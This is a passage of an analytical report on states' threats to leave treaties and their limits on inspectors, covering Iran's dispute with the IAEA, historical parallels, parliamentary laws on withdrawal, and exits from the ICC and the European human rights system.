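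The IAEA and Western governments believed in early 2026 that most of the stock had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular traffic around an entrance. The IAEA asked to look inside, and Iran replied that the site had been attacked illegally.

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

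### Is it too dangerous to let inspectors in?

Iran says it has not chosen to restrict inspectors since the attacks. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that inspections are impossible in wartime and noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. Najafi also cited two rules in the Vienna Convention that can excuse a state when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. In November 2026, Iran added that it could not even discuss the inspectors' return while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

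The IAEA replies that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. It says its inspectors are ready to return at short notice and has suggested gradual technical steps. The E3 and the United States concede that safety concerns have affected inspections, but say in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no "technical or nuclear safety reason" now keeps inspectors out. That phrase applies more clearly to radiation and collapsed buildings than to the risk of another air strike. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that inspectors worked at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June 2026 and that the United States was bombing Iran again a week later, so Iran's fear for their safety had a basis.

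The war does not explain everything Iran has withheld, however. Attacks hit the Bushehr site in March and April, damaging a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, yet Iran let inspectors in that June and again in September. For the new plant at Isfahan, the agency offered to examine the design documents in Tehran instead of at the site, but Iran did not take up the offer. Najafi called the loss of continuity of knowledge "a direct consequence of the unlawful war", but the loss of the centrifuge record dates from 2021 and 2022, before the war.

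The legal argument has a similar weakness. Under the Vienna Convention, a temporary impossibility can justify suspending a treaty only while the impossibility lasts, and it is hard to see how this could cover plants that were not bombed. Najafi also insisted that Iran had not suspended its obligations, which is difficult to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

Iran has a better reason for not saying where its uranium is, though it states this one less openly. An honest account would be a list of targets if it leaked. Iran has complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed the need for confidentiality. The IAEA cannot guarantee that Israel and the United States will not bomb what its inspectors find, so this worry could remain even if the inspectors themselves were safer.

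The IAEA's glossary treats an inability to meet a safeguards objective as a possible anomaly "regardless of the reason". Iran's safeguards agreement lets the Board report Iran when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board therefore does not need proof of diversion, and it can report Iran even though, as Najafi pointed out, the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

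### Iraq in 1998 and Russia in 2022

Iraq also restricted in stages the inspections that the Security Council had imposed after the 1991 Gulf War. On 5 August 1998 it stopped visits to new sites but allowed monitoring of known ones to continue. On 31 October it halted all work by the UN Special Commission, which dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. It backed down in mid-November, when American air strikes were imminent, but a month later the commission's head reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq kept them out until November 2002 but remained a member of the NPT throughout.

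The refusal brought Iraq somewhat better terms. In December 1999 the Security Council removed the limit on Iraqi oil sales, partly for humanitarian reasons, and offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of cooperation with a new inspection body. Iraq rejected the inspections. When the United States and Britain argued for war in 2002 and 2003, nobody outside Iraq had reliable evidence about the previous four years. Inspectors found no stocks of banned weapons in the few months they had, but could not account for everything, and the invasion went ahead. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no such stocks. Saddam Hussein told his interrogators that he had worried more about looking weak to Iran than about the consequences of keeping inspectors out.

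Russia blocked inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, without leaving the treaty. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's long-range nuclear forces. Both had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was not complying with the treaty. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data on its forces but said that it would keep to the treaty's limits on their size.

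New START had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Suspension still suited Russia better than withdrawal, because Russia could stop sharing data without a notice period and keep refusing inspections while the limits on American forces stayed in place.

The United States could respond to Russia's suspension by withholding the same information and access, which the IAEA cannot do to Iran. In 2023 it stopped sending Russia data on its forces and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries therefore lost information about each other's forces, but the United States did not abandon Ukraine to get the inspections back. The suspension lasted until the treaty expired.

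### Has restriction won more than threats to leave?

Restricting inspectors has probably worked for Iran, though mostly because a state can limit what inspectors see without anyone's consent. The concessions Iran has won by bargaining are small. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned censure after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited Grossi to Tehran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Iran had thus traded back part of the access it had cut seven months earlier. In the summer of 2025 the E3 wanted the return of inspectors, among other things, in exchange for delaying snapback. Iran has won no concession as clear as the dropped censure by threatening to leave the treaty.

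But restricting inspectors did not achieve Iran's largest aim, which was to escape sanctions. The United States did not lift its sanctions in 2021 to save the camera recordings, and the Cairo agreement of September 2025 did not stop UN sanctions from returning later that month. North Korea got far more by combining restrictions on inspectors with a threat to withdraw. Its withdrawal notice led the United States to negotiate in 1993, and it had also obstructed inspectors for months before the United States offered it oil and reactors in 1994.

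The consequences of restricting inspectors came late, so they were easy to underestimate. The Board found Iran in non-compliance more than four years after Iran first restricted inspectors, and it did so over undeclared material, not the restrictions. By then Iran's enemies had good reason to assume the worst about how many centrifuges it had hidden. It is unclear how far that influenced the decision to bomb, since Iran's 60 per cent uranium was alarming enough and inspectors had measured it. Iraq is the stronger warning, because it was invaded over weapons it did not have, and it could not prove their absence.

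Gaps in the inspection record do less harm to a state that is building a weapon, because a complete record would reveal the work. A state that is not building one, or that might later want to trade its programme for sanctions relief, loses the ability to prove that it has kept its side of an agreement. Any future agreement with Iran will probably need wider inspections than the 2015 one, to make up for centrifuges that inspectors did not count.

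Iran's gains from restricting inspectors also may not come from the restrictions alone. Governments may have tolerated each cut in inspectors' access partly because they feared that a harsh response would push Iran out of the NPT. If so, the threat to leave protected the restrictions, even though no one made direct concessions to it. The best evidence on this would be the E3's private deliberations before the Board meetings of 2021 and 2023.

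## Do laws passed by parliaments make the threat stronger?

When Iran made its first large cut to inspections, in February 2021, it told the IAEA that a new law required the cut. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a government might welcome such a law. If negotiators are free to accept poor terms, the other side will press them to do so, knowing they prefer a poor deal to none. But if a law forbids them to accept those terms, and the legislature will not meet in time to change it, the other side must offer more or go without a deal. Political scientists call this tactic "tying one's hands".

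Political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments while also seeking approval at home, usually from a parliament. Putnam called the range of agreements that could win that approval the "win-set". A leader with a small win-set can truthfully say that nothing less will pass. But if it is too small, there may be no deal that both countries can approve, even when both leaders want one. Leaders can also gain by exaggerating the opposition they face at home, so foreign governments have reason to doubt them.

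A parliament could pass a law ordering the government to leave a treaty if sanctions return. To back down, the government would have to break the law or get it repealed. This would make retreat harder, as a public promise does in the inspection game.

### Iran's law of December 2020

Iran's parliament passed its Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions on 1 December 2020, four days after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. NIAC's translation, *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, shows that the law left the government little discretion. Iran's atomic energy organisation had to begin enriching uranium to 20 per cent immediately and stockpile at least 120 kilograms of it a year. It had three months to start running 1,000 second-generation centrifuges and five months to open a uranium metal plant. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal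 penalties.

Article 6 contained the threat to other governments. Iran's government had to stop all inspections beyond its basic safeguards agreement, including those under the Additional Protocol, unless the remaining parties to the 2015 nuclear deal restored Iran's banking links and removed the obstacles to its oil sales. Lawmakers first set a deadline of one month but described it as two months a day later, according to Iran News' *2 months set to stop Additional Protocol implementation*. The law took effect on 25 December 2020, so the two months, counted in the Iranian calendar, ended on 23 February 2021.

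Foreign Minister Zarif used the law abroad much as Schelling would have advised. He told a conference in Rome that the government would have to comply once the law had passed every legal stage, and that the United States and the other parties could prevent this by meeting their obligations. At home, President Rouhani told parliament, "Don't rush! Let us do our job!" The Washington Institute's *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, which records both messages, judged the law to be as much theatre as reality. It cited the 2015 nuclear deal, which some lawmakers had threatened to block but parliament approved in less than 20 minutes after Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei sent word that it should.

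Iran acted on the law. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, endorsed it within days, according to China Daily's *Iran's National Security Council backs law reducing nuke checks* (2020). IranWire reported that Zarif later said Khamenei had told him and Rouhani that the law "must be carried out". Iran resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January and stopped applying the Additional Protocol on the day of the deadline.

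Grossi believed the threat. He flew to Tehran just before the deadline and said afterwards, "This law is going to be applied." He worked within it, agreeing with the government on a temporary arrangement, "compatible with the Law", that preserved some monitoring for up to three months. According to the United States Institute of Peace, parliament voted by 221 to 6 to review a report that called the arrangement a "clear violation" of the law. It also asked the judiciary to hold Rouhani to account. The government nevertheless extended the arrangement by a month in May. After it lapsed in June, the foreign ministry said there had been no new decision about deleting the camera recordings, although hardline lawmakers had demanded their deletion. The government could therefore soften the law's effects, but it still applied the law on time.

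The law helped make Iran's threat believable, but the United States did not lift its sanctions. The deadline came only 34 days after President Biden took office, and no new administration could have restored Iran's banking and oil trade so quickly. Washington also could not be sure that lifting sanctions would bring back the inspections. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021* (2021), Iran describes the steps as reversible, but Article 7 of the law required only that the government report on any sanctions relief and that two parliamentary committees assess the report.

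Rouhani later blamed the law for preventing his government from ending the sanctions before he left office in August 2021. The excuse was convenient, but Putnam's theory would also predict this failure if parliament had made the win-set (the range of deals acceptable at home) too small.

### The law of July 2025

Iran's next law on inspections left the government some discretion. Parliament passed it after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, with 221 of the 223 lawmakers present voting in favour, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. It banned new cameras, visits by inspectors and reports to the IAEA. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi called it "binding on us" in see.mv's *Non-cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog becomes law in Iran*. However, the Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending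 cooperation with IAEA* explains that the law left decisions about future cooperation to the Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs.

The 2025 law showed how angry Iran's lawmakers were, but it did little to limit what Iran could offer in negotiations. It let the government readmit inspectors whenever the council approved, whereas Rouhani's government had needed a disputed reading of the 2020 law to preserve some monitoring. The day after the 2025 law took effect, Araghchi said Iran remained committed to the NPT and would channel its cooperation with the IAEA through the council, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). By September he had negotiated the Cairo agreement on resuming inspections.

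### Bills to leave the NPT

Neither law ordered Iran to leave the NPT. Lawmakers have repeatedly proposed bills that would do so, but parliament had passed none by late November 2026.

The proposal that came closest to binding the government dates from September 2025, when UN sanctions were about to return. Lawmakers had submitted about 15 drafts, and parliament's security committee settled on one that would require the government to give notice of withdrawal from the NPT if the sanctions returned. Ebrahim Rezaei, the committee's spokesman, said that the notice would go to the IAEA's Board, although Article X requires it to go to the other parties and the Security Council. When President Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the treaty, Rezaei replied that the president "cannot impose his opinion on Parliament". Eghtesad Online's *Commission Finalizes Draft on Iran's NPT Withdrawal, Parliament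 Yet to Decide* (2025) reports that the draft was still not on parliament's agenda on 29 September, after the sanctions had returned.

The delay came even though Iran's parliament has a fast procedure, called triple urgency, that lets it debate a bill at once and vote on its principles and details the same day. Members of the Guardian Council, which can veto laws, attend the session to rule on whether the bill is constitutional. A senior lawmaker had announced such a debate for 7 September, according to Iran International's *Iran's parliament to debate urgent bill on quitting NPT* (2025). Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the nuclear programme, said at the time that the decision belonged to Khamenei.

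Another lawmaker, Malek Shariati, introduced a withdrawal bill on 28 March 2026, a month into the war. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reported that lawmakers planned to treat the bill with triple urgency too, but that parliament had not met in person since the bombing began. Iran meanwhile submitted five working papers to the NPT's review conference, which suggests the government did not expect to leave soon.

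On 20 September 2026, eleven days after the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted another triple-urgency bill. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership only harmed Iran. Vetogate reported his proposal alongside remarks by Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, the legislator who said that higher officials had ruled out leaving. Ardestani also warned that announcing a withdrawal could distance China and Russia from Iran.

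Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad still said parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). But on 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the security committee, said that several bills were ready and that parliament would act urgently once Iran's leaders agreed, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The Azerbaijani site Haqqin quotes him as saying that parliament would then give officials "legal cover".

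The bill makes Iran's threat to leave the NPT hardly any more believable. A parliament that waits for its leaders' permission cannot commit them to leaving, and foreign governments can tell from what Ardestani and Azizi say that the decision lies elsewhere. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, told DW that leaving the treaty had often come up but had never become government policy. The bills could still let Iran give notice of withdrawal more quickly if its leaders decided to leave.

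### Russia's conditions for START II

Russia's parliament set conditions for leaving START II in the law that ratified it. The treaty, which Russia and the United States signed in 1993, would have reduced each country's long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned land-based missiles that carried more than one warhead. The Duma, the lower house, did not approve it until April 2000. The ratification law listed events that would entitle Russia to withdraw, including an American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. It also prevented Russia from bringing START II into force until the United States had ratified several agreements from 1997, some of them on missile defence. The US Senate never approved those agreements, so START II never took effect.

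President Putin went further than the law, telling the Duma that if the United States destroyed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia would leave the whole system of arms control treaties. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

Russia carried out the threat in the law, but the threat had not deterred the United States. The Bush administration wanted missile defences more than it wanted START II. Three weeks earlier, the administration had signed a looser treaty with Russia that reduced warheads and left each country free to choose its own mix of missiles.

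The law also allowed Russia to withdraw but did not require it to. Abandoning START II suited Russia, which could now keep its multiple-warhead missiles instead of paying to replace them. Carrying out Putin's wider threat would have harmed Russia much more, and he did not do it. Russia remained in the first START treaty until it expired in 2009.

### American votes on leaving the WTO

The United States joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules and judges disputes about them, under a 1994 act that lets Congress consider a resolution every five years to withdraw its approval of membership. Both houses have to pass the resolution, and the president can veto it. The House of Representatives rejected such resolutions by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Regular votes can make a threat to leave less believable, because they show how large the majority for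 staying is.

In 1995 Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, proposed a bill under which five American appeals court judges would have reviewed World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings against the United States. If the judges found three times in five years that WTO panels had exceeded their authority or otherwise acted improperly, members of Congress could have called for a vote on leaving the organization.

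Dole's plan resembled Iran's threats because it would have made leaving the WTO a possible response to enforcement. But a correct ruling against the United States would not have counted towards a withdrawal vote, so if the judges were fair, the plan offered little protection for a plain violation. Even if a vote was held, it might have failed, or the president might have vetoed the result. Congress never passed the plan. The United States later weakened the WTO's courts without leaving, by blocking appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases.

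### A law against leaving NATO

A legislature can also make it harder for a government to leave a treaty. In December 2023 the US Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. It also banned spending on an unauthorised withdrawal. The law makes a threat like President Trump's in 2018 harder to believe, which should reassure the allies, but it also removes whatever leverage the threat gives a president when asking them to spend more on defence.

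The 2023 law on leaving NATO might not stop a determined president. The US Constitution does not say who may end a treaty. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide the case. A president could claim that the 2023 law is unconstitutional, and a court might again refuse to rule. The president could also stay in NATO but announce that the United States would not defend its allies, which would deprive them of most of the benefit of membership.

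### When a law binds

Iran's 2020 law came closest to the kind of binding commitment Schelling described. It ordered the government to act by a set date, made disobedience a crime, and had no waiver provision. But it was probably effective mainly because Khamenei wanted it carried out. He had got the 2015 deal through parliament in minutes, and could presumably have had this law changed almost as fast. The law therefore gave other governments better evidence of what he had decided than of any limit on his choices.

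A law constrains a government more when the legislature is independent enough to refuse to change it. Congress is that independent, but its WTO law left the decision whether to leave to a later vote, as Dole's bill would have done. Kenya's parliament has voted to leave the International Criminal Court, but Kenya stayed. Legislators may avoid ordering a withdrawal in advance because they do not know what the circumstances will be, which is also why governments avoid committing themselves to penalties for withdrawal. None of these countries had a law in force that required it to leave a treaty if a particular event occurred, so the strongest form of the tied-hands argument remains untested.

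When a parliament acts on an exit threat, the other members should therefore check whether the measure has passed, whether it requires the government to leave or only permits it, and who can suspend it. Iran's withdrawal bills should hardly change their estimate of the chance that the threat is real. A law like Iran's 2020 law should raise that estimate considerably, but that alone does not mean they should give way. The United States had good reason to believe Iran's threat in 2021 and Russia's before 2002, and both times it decided that it would lose less if the threat was carried out than if it made the concessions.

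## Threats to leave international courts and human rights bodies

Kenya's parliament voted to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2010 and again in 2013, while the court was pursuing some of the country's most powerful politicians. The ICC, based in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts cannot or will not. Its judges decide cases independently, but the member states elect them, write the rules of procedure and fund the court, so a government can press the other members for changes that would help it withstand a case.

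### Kenya and the rules on attending trial

More than 1,100 people died in violence after Kenya's election of December 2007. In December 2010 the ICC's prosecutor named six suspects, including the politicians Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, and a week later parliament passed a motion calling for withdrawal from the court. Voters elected Kenyatta president and Ruto deputy president in March 2013. Parliament passed a second motion for withdrawal that September, as Ruto's trial was opening. Neither motion bound the government, which never gave notice of withdrawal.

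The African Union, to which nearly all African states belonged, supported Kenya. All the court's investigations at the time were in Africa, although several of the governments concerned had asked for them. Before a special summit in October 2013, there was much talk of African members leaving the court together. The leaders did not agree to leave, but they declared that no serving head of state should have to appear before an international court, and they asked the UN Security Council to postpone the Kenyan cases for a year. In November the proposal won seven votes in the Council, two short of the nine it needed.

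Twelve days later the ICC's members changed the rules on attending trial. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires the accused to be present. Under one new rule, a defendant with "extraordinary public duties at the highest national level" can ask to stay away and be represented by a lawyer. Judges decide each request, and the rule covers only people who have answered a summons, not those under arrest. Another new rule lets some defendants attend partly by video.

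The threat of a mass exit probably hastened this change, since 34 of the court's 122 members were African and the Security Council had just turned them down. But it was not the only cause. In June 2013, before parliament's second vote, trial judges had already excused Ruto from most of his hearings, and in October the appeals judges narrowed that permission but kept it. The September attack by gunmen on a Nairobi shopping centre also made it harder to argue that Kenya's leaders should spend months in The Hague.

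The concession was small, since Ruto's trial went on and Kenyatta still had to appear at a hearing in October 2014. He briefly handed his powers to Ruto to attend it. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta that December, complaining that Kenya's government had withheld evidence. Judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016 without acquitting him, after several witnesses had changed their accounts or refused to testify.

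Kenya won a more useful concession in 2015. The prosecutor wanted to use those witnesses' earlier recorded statements under another rule that the members had changed in 2013. Kenya demanded that the members confirm that this rule did not apply to cases already under way, and again raised the possibility of leaving. The members included an understanding to that effect in the report of their meeting. Three months later the appeals judges excluded the statements on the ground that the court could not apply the new rule retroactively against a defendant. They might have ruled the same way without any pressure. Kenya's best defence was to remain a member and not cooperate, much as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors.

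### Two reversals and two exits

Three African governments gave notice in October and November 2016 that they would withdraw from the International Criminal Court (ICC). One of them, South Africa, was in dispute with the court over Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, whom the ICC wanted for genocide in Darfur. He attended a summit in Johannesburg in June 2015, and the government let him fly home although a South African court had ordered it to keep him in the country.

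In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the South African government could not give notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval. The constitution requires parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country, and the judges reasoned that leaving a treaty therefore requires parliament's approval too. They ordered the government to revoke its notice, which it did in March. The ruling still allowed parliament to approve a new notice, but the government never got a bill through.

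The Gambia's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court depended on President Yahya Jammeh staying in power. His information minister said that the court persecuted Africans while ignoring Western crimes. Jammeh lost an election in December 2016, and his successor, Adama Barrow, cancelled the notice in February 2017.

Burundi and the Philippines both left the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor had begun a preliminary examination of each country, the stage at which she decides whether to seek a full investigation. The Burundi examination concerned killings and torture after President Pierre Nkurunziza sought a third term in 2015. The Philippine one concerned thousands of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs", and Duterte announced the withdrawal five weeks after the prosecutor announced her examination.

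Philippine senators asked their Supreme Court to stop the country's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, much as South Africa's opposition had done in its own courts. The Philippine court dismissed the case as moot in March 2021, two years after the withdrawal took effect. South Africa's court ruled within the one-year notice period, when the government could still cancel its withdrawal. A long notice period gives domestic opponents time to act, but the three months required by Article X of the NPT are barely enough.

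None of the four got the court to drop an inquiry. South Africa had also complained that the rules on consulting the court about an arrest were unclear. Members later adopted guidance on such consultations, but South Africa revoked its notice because of a court ruling.

### What leaving does not end

Article 127 of the Rome Statute lets a member state withdraw on one year's notice. The state stays bound by obligations that arose while it was a member, including any money it owes. It must keep cooperating with investigations and trials that began before it left. Its exit also does not affect any matter "already under consideration by the Court" before the withdrawal took effect.

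That last phrase is open to dispute. In Burundi's case the judges authorised a full investigation on 25 October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect, so the court had clearly started in time. In the Philippine case they did so only in September 2021, more than two years after the withdrawal. Duterte's lawyers argued that the prosecutor's preliminary examination did not count as consideration by the court. In October 2025 the judges decided that it did. On this reading, a government can escape inquiry into earlier crimes only if it leaves before the prosecutor takes any formal interest, and the prosecutor has a year to act after the government gives notice.

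Philippine police arrested Duterte in Manila on 11 March 2025, nearly six years after the Philippines left the International Criminal Court, and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. The court's judges had confirmed the charges against him by August 2026, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* (2026).

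Duterte's detention depended on the Philippine government's cooperation as well as the treaty. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, had said for years that the government would not help the International Criminal Court. Marcos changed course after his alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, the vice president, broke down. Burundi had no such political split, and the court announced no arrests in the first seven years of its investigation there. Withdrawal protected Duterte for as long as his allies were in power. A leader considering withdrawal for the same protection would have to trust every future government, including those run by rivals, not to cooperate with the court.

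### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced in April 2025 that his country would leave the ICC. He was hosting Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, whom the court wanted for alleged war crimes in Gaza. Judges later found that Hungary had broken its duty to arrest him. Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had campaigned on restoring the rule of law and relations with the European Union. Parliament voted 133 to 37 to stay, according to DT Next's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court*. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) dates the cancellation to 29 May, four days before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

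Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC), but did not send formal notice until nine months later. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) notes that in their letters the three governments accuse the court of political bias and do not mention the international condemnation of atrocities by their own forces. The ICC has investigated crimes in Mali since 2013 and convicted two people.

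In July 2026 the United States, which has never joined the ICC, began a campaign to dismantle it. American officials object to the warrants for Israeli leaders and to past investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. They urged members to leave and, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, threatened to cut aid to countries that kept supporting the court. Chad gave notice of withdrawal on 27 July. It complained in its formal notice that the court had strayed from its original objectives, but its foreign minister also cited a telephone call on 23 July in which an American official asked Chad to reconsider its membership (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*).

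| State | Notice given | What came before it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | Preliminary examination of killings at home | Left in October 2017 |
| South Africa | October 2016 | Failure to arrest Bashir | Revoked in March 2017 |
| The Gambia | November 2016 | Complaints of anti-African bias | Revoked in February 2017 |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Preliminary examination of the drug war | Left in March 2019 |
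| Hungary | June 2025 | Netanyahu's visit | Revoked in May 2026 |
| Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger | June 2026 | Complaints of bias; investigation in Mali | Due to leave in June 2027 |
| Venezuela | July 2026 | Investigation of its officials | Due to leave in July 2027 |
| Chad | July 2026 | American request | Due to leave in July 2027 |
| Naoero (formerly Nauru) | By late September 2026 | American campaign | Due to leave in 2027 |
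| Tajikistan | November 2026 | Criticism for not arresting Vladimir Putin | Due to leave in November 2027 |

Of the five states whose notices of withdrawal have been resolved, two left and three stayed. That exit rate is higher than the 10 to 20 per cent estimated for threats in general, but five cases are very few, and formal notice is a stronger signal than a speech. Counting Kenya and the other governments that only talked about leaving would lower the rate.

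The seven pending notices could still be revoked or take effect. Venezuela called its decision "irrevocable", but that word has no legal effect before July 2027. Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026) reports that the prosecutor's investigation continues.

The other members have mainly expressed regret and offered to talk. In August 2026 they urged Chad and Venezuela to raise their grievances in the members' assembly instead of leaving. They could offer little else. Venezuela wants the court to leave its officials alone, which only the prosecutor and judges can grant, and Chad's stated reason was a request from Washington. An outside power can increase what a government loses by staying, and so cause exits that no change in the court's rules would prevent.

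Whether more countries will leave is uncertain. The headline of Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026) suggested in September that the American campaign had achieved little, but Tajikistan gave notice two months later. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) counts 125 members, including the seven that are leaving. DW's *Why do most African countries stay with the ICC?* (2026) found that most African governments still trust the court. Vabulas told Khan that about 80 per cent of Africans surveyed want their countries to stay in such bodies, and that most research finds no bias against Africa once it allows for where the worst crimes occur.

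### Britain and prisoner voting

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. It belongs to the Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. In 2005 the court ruled that Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners was unlawful because it applied regardless of their crime or sentence. Successive governments left the ban in place, and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep it. Some Conservative members of parliament wanted to leave the Convention altogether.

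Britain chaired the Council of Europe when its members met in Brighton in April 2012. An early British draft would have stopped the European Court of Human Rights from hearing most complaints that national courts had already considered properly, but the other governments did not accept that. The final Brighton Declaration instead promised to add to the preamble of the European Convention on Human Rights that states have the main responsibility for protecting rights and some latitude, the "margin of appreciation", in how they do so. Protocol 15 made this addition and cut the time for bringing a complaint from six months to four. It came into force in 2021, after every member had ratified it.

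British anger about prisoner voting helped put these reforms on the agenda, but a threat to leave probably did not win them. The British government at the Brighton conference was a coalition whose junior partner, the Liberal Democrats, firmly opposed withdrawal. The court also had about 150,000 cases waiting, and governments had already held two conferences on reform. The Conservatives made a clear conditional threat only in October 2014, when a party paper said Britain would leave if the Council of Europe did not let it treat the court's judgments as advice. The Council of Europe did not agree, and Britain stayed.

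In May 2012, in an Italian case, the court upheld its 2005 ruling on prisoner voting but accepted Italy's narrower ban. Britain settled the matter in 2017 by allowing prisoners on temporary release to vote, which affected about 100 people at a time. The Council of Europe accepted this, which was a considerable retreat. Britain had got its way by refusing to comply for twelve years. The threat to leave was at its weakest when the settlement came, because Theresa May's government had promised to remain in the Convention for the whole of that parliament.

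### Russia's return in 2019

Russia got a clearer concession from the Council of Europe. After it seized Crimea in 2014, the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly took away the Russian delegates' voting rights. The delegates stopped attending, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution, about 7 per cent of the budget. Russian officials said the country might leave the Council. In June 2019 the Assembly voted by 118 to 62 to change its rules so that it could no longer remove voting rights when it reviewed a delegation's credentials. The Russian delegates returned that week, and payments resumed.

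The threat to leave and the missing money almost certainly caused this change, since Russia had done nothing about Crimea. Supporters had a serious reason to give way, because Russia's citizens would lose the right to take complaints to Strasbourg if it left, and Russia was one of the largest sources of the court's cases. They kept that right for only a little over three more years. In March 2022, after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was leaving, and the Council of Europe expelled it the next day. The court still rules on complaints about what Russia did up to September 2022, when the Convention ceased to bind it, but Russia has passed a law against carrying out the new judgments.

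### Migration rulings

Migration has since replaced prisoner voting as the main complaint against the Strasbourg court. In June 2022 the court issued an urgent order that stopped Britain from putting an asylum seeker on a flight to Rwanda, and British ministers began to speak openly of leaving. The court kept its power to issue such orders but later tightened its rules on them, and it now names the judges who make them, as the British government had wanted. The timing suggests that British pressure had some effect, though lawyers who supported the court had also criticised the anonymous orders.

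In May 2025 the leaders of nine countries, led by Denmark and Italy, published a letter arguing that the European Court of Human Rights had gone too far in limiting the expulsion of foreign criminals. By December, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members had backed a statement calling for a narrower reading of the bans on degrading treatment and on interference with family life. All 46 agreed to prepare a declaration on migration for their meeting in Moldova in May 2026. Such a declaration does not amend the European Convention on Human Rights, and judges can decide how much weight to give it.

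These governments were asking to change a rule for everybody, not threatening to leave, and with 27 signatures they hardly needed a threat. Parties outside government still influenced the debate by supporting withdrawal. The British Conservatives, by then in opposition, adopted it as party policy in October 2025, and the populist party Reform UK already favoured it. Ministers could therefore argue that the court had to change to keep Britain after the next election. Putnam's two-level game would predict this argument, but the opponents at home were real, and the government itself wanted the same reforms.

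### Why one exit endangers the others less

A state that leaves an arms control treaty may expose its neighbours to new weapons, but Burundi's withdrawal from the ICC put Kenya and Belgium in no more danger than before. Most of the harm fell on Burundians, who lost a court that might have heard their case after future crimes. In the bargaining model, both the small loss to other governments (*C*) and the large later harm from a concession (*r*) favour refusing concessions; *r* is large because every accused leader could ask for the same treatment. However, the model includes only governments' losses, and victims might reasonably put *C* much higher.

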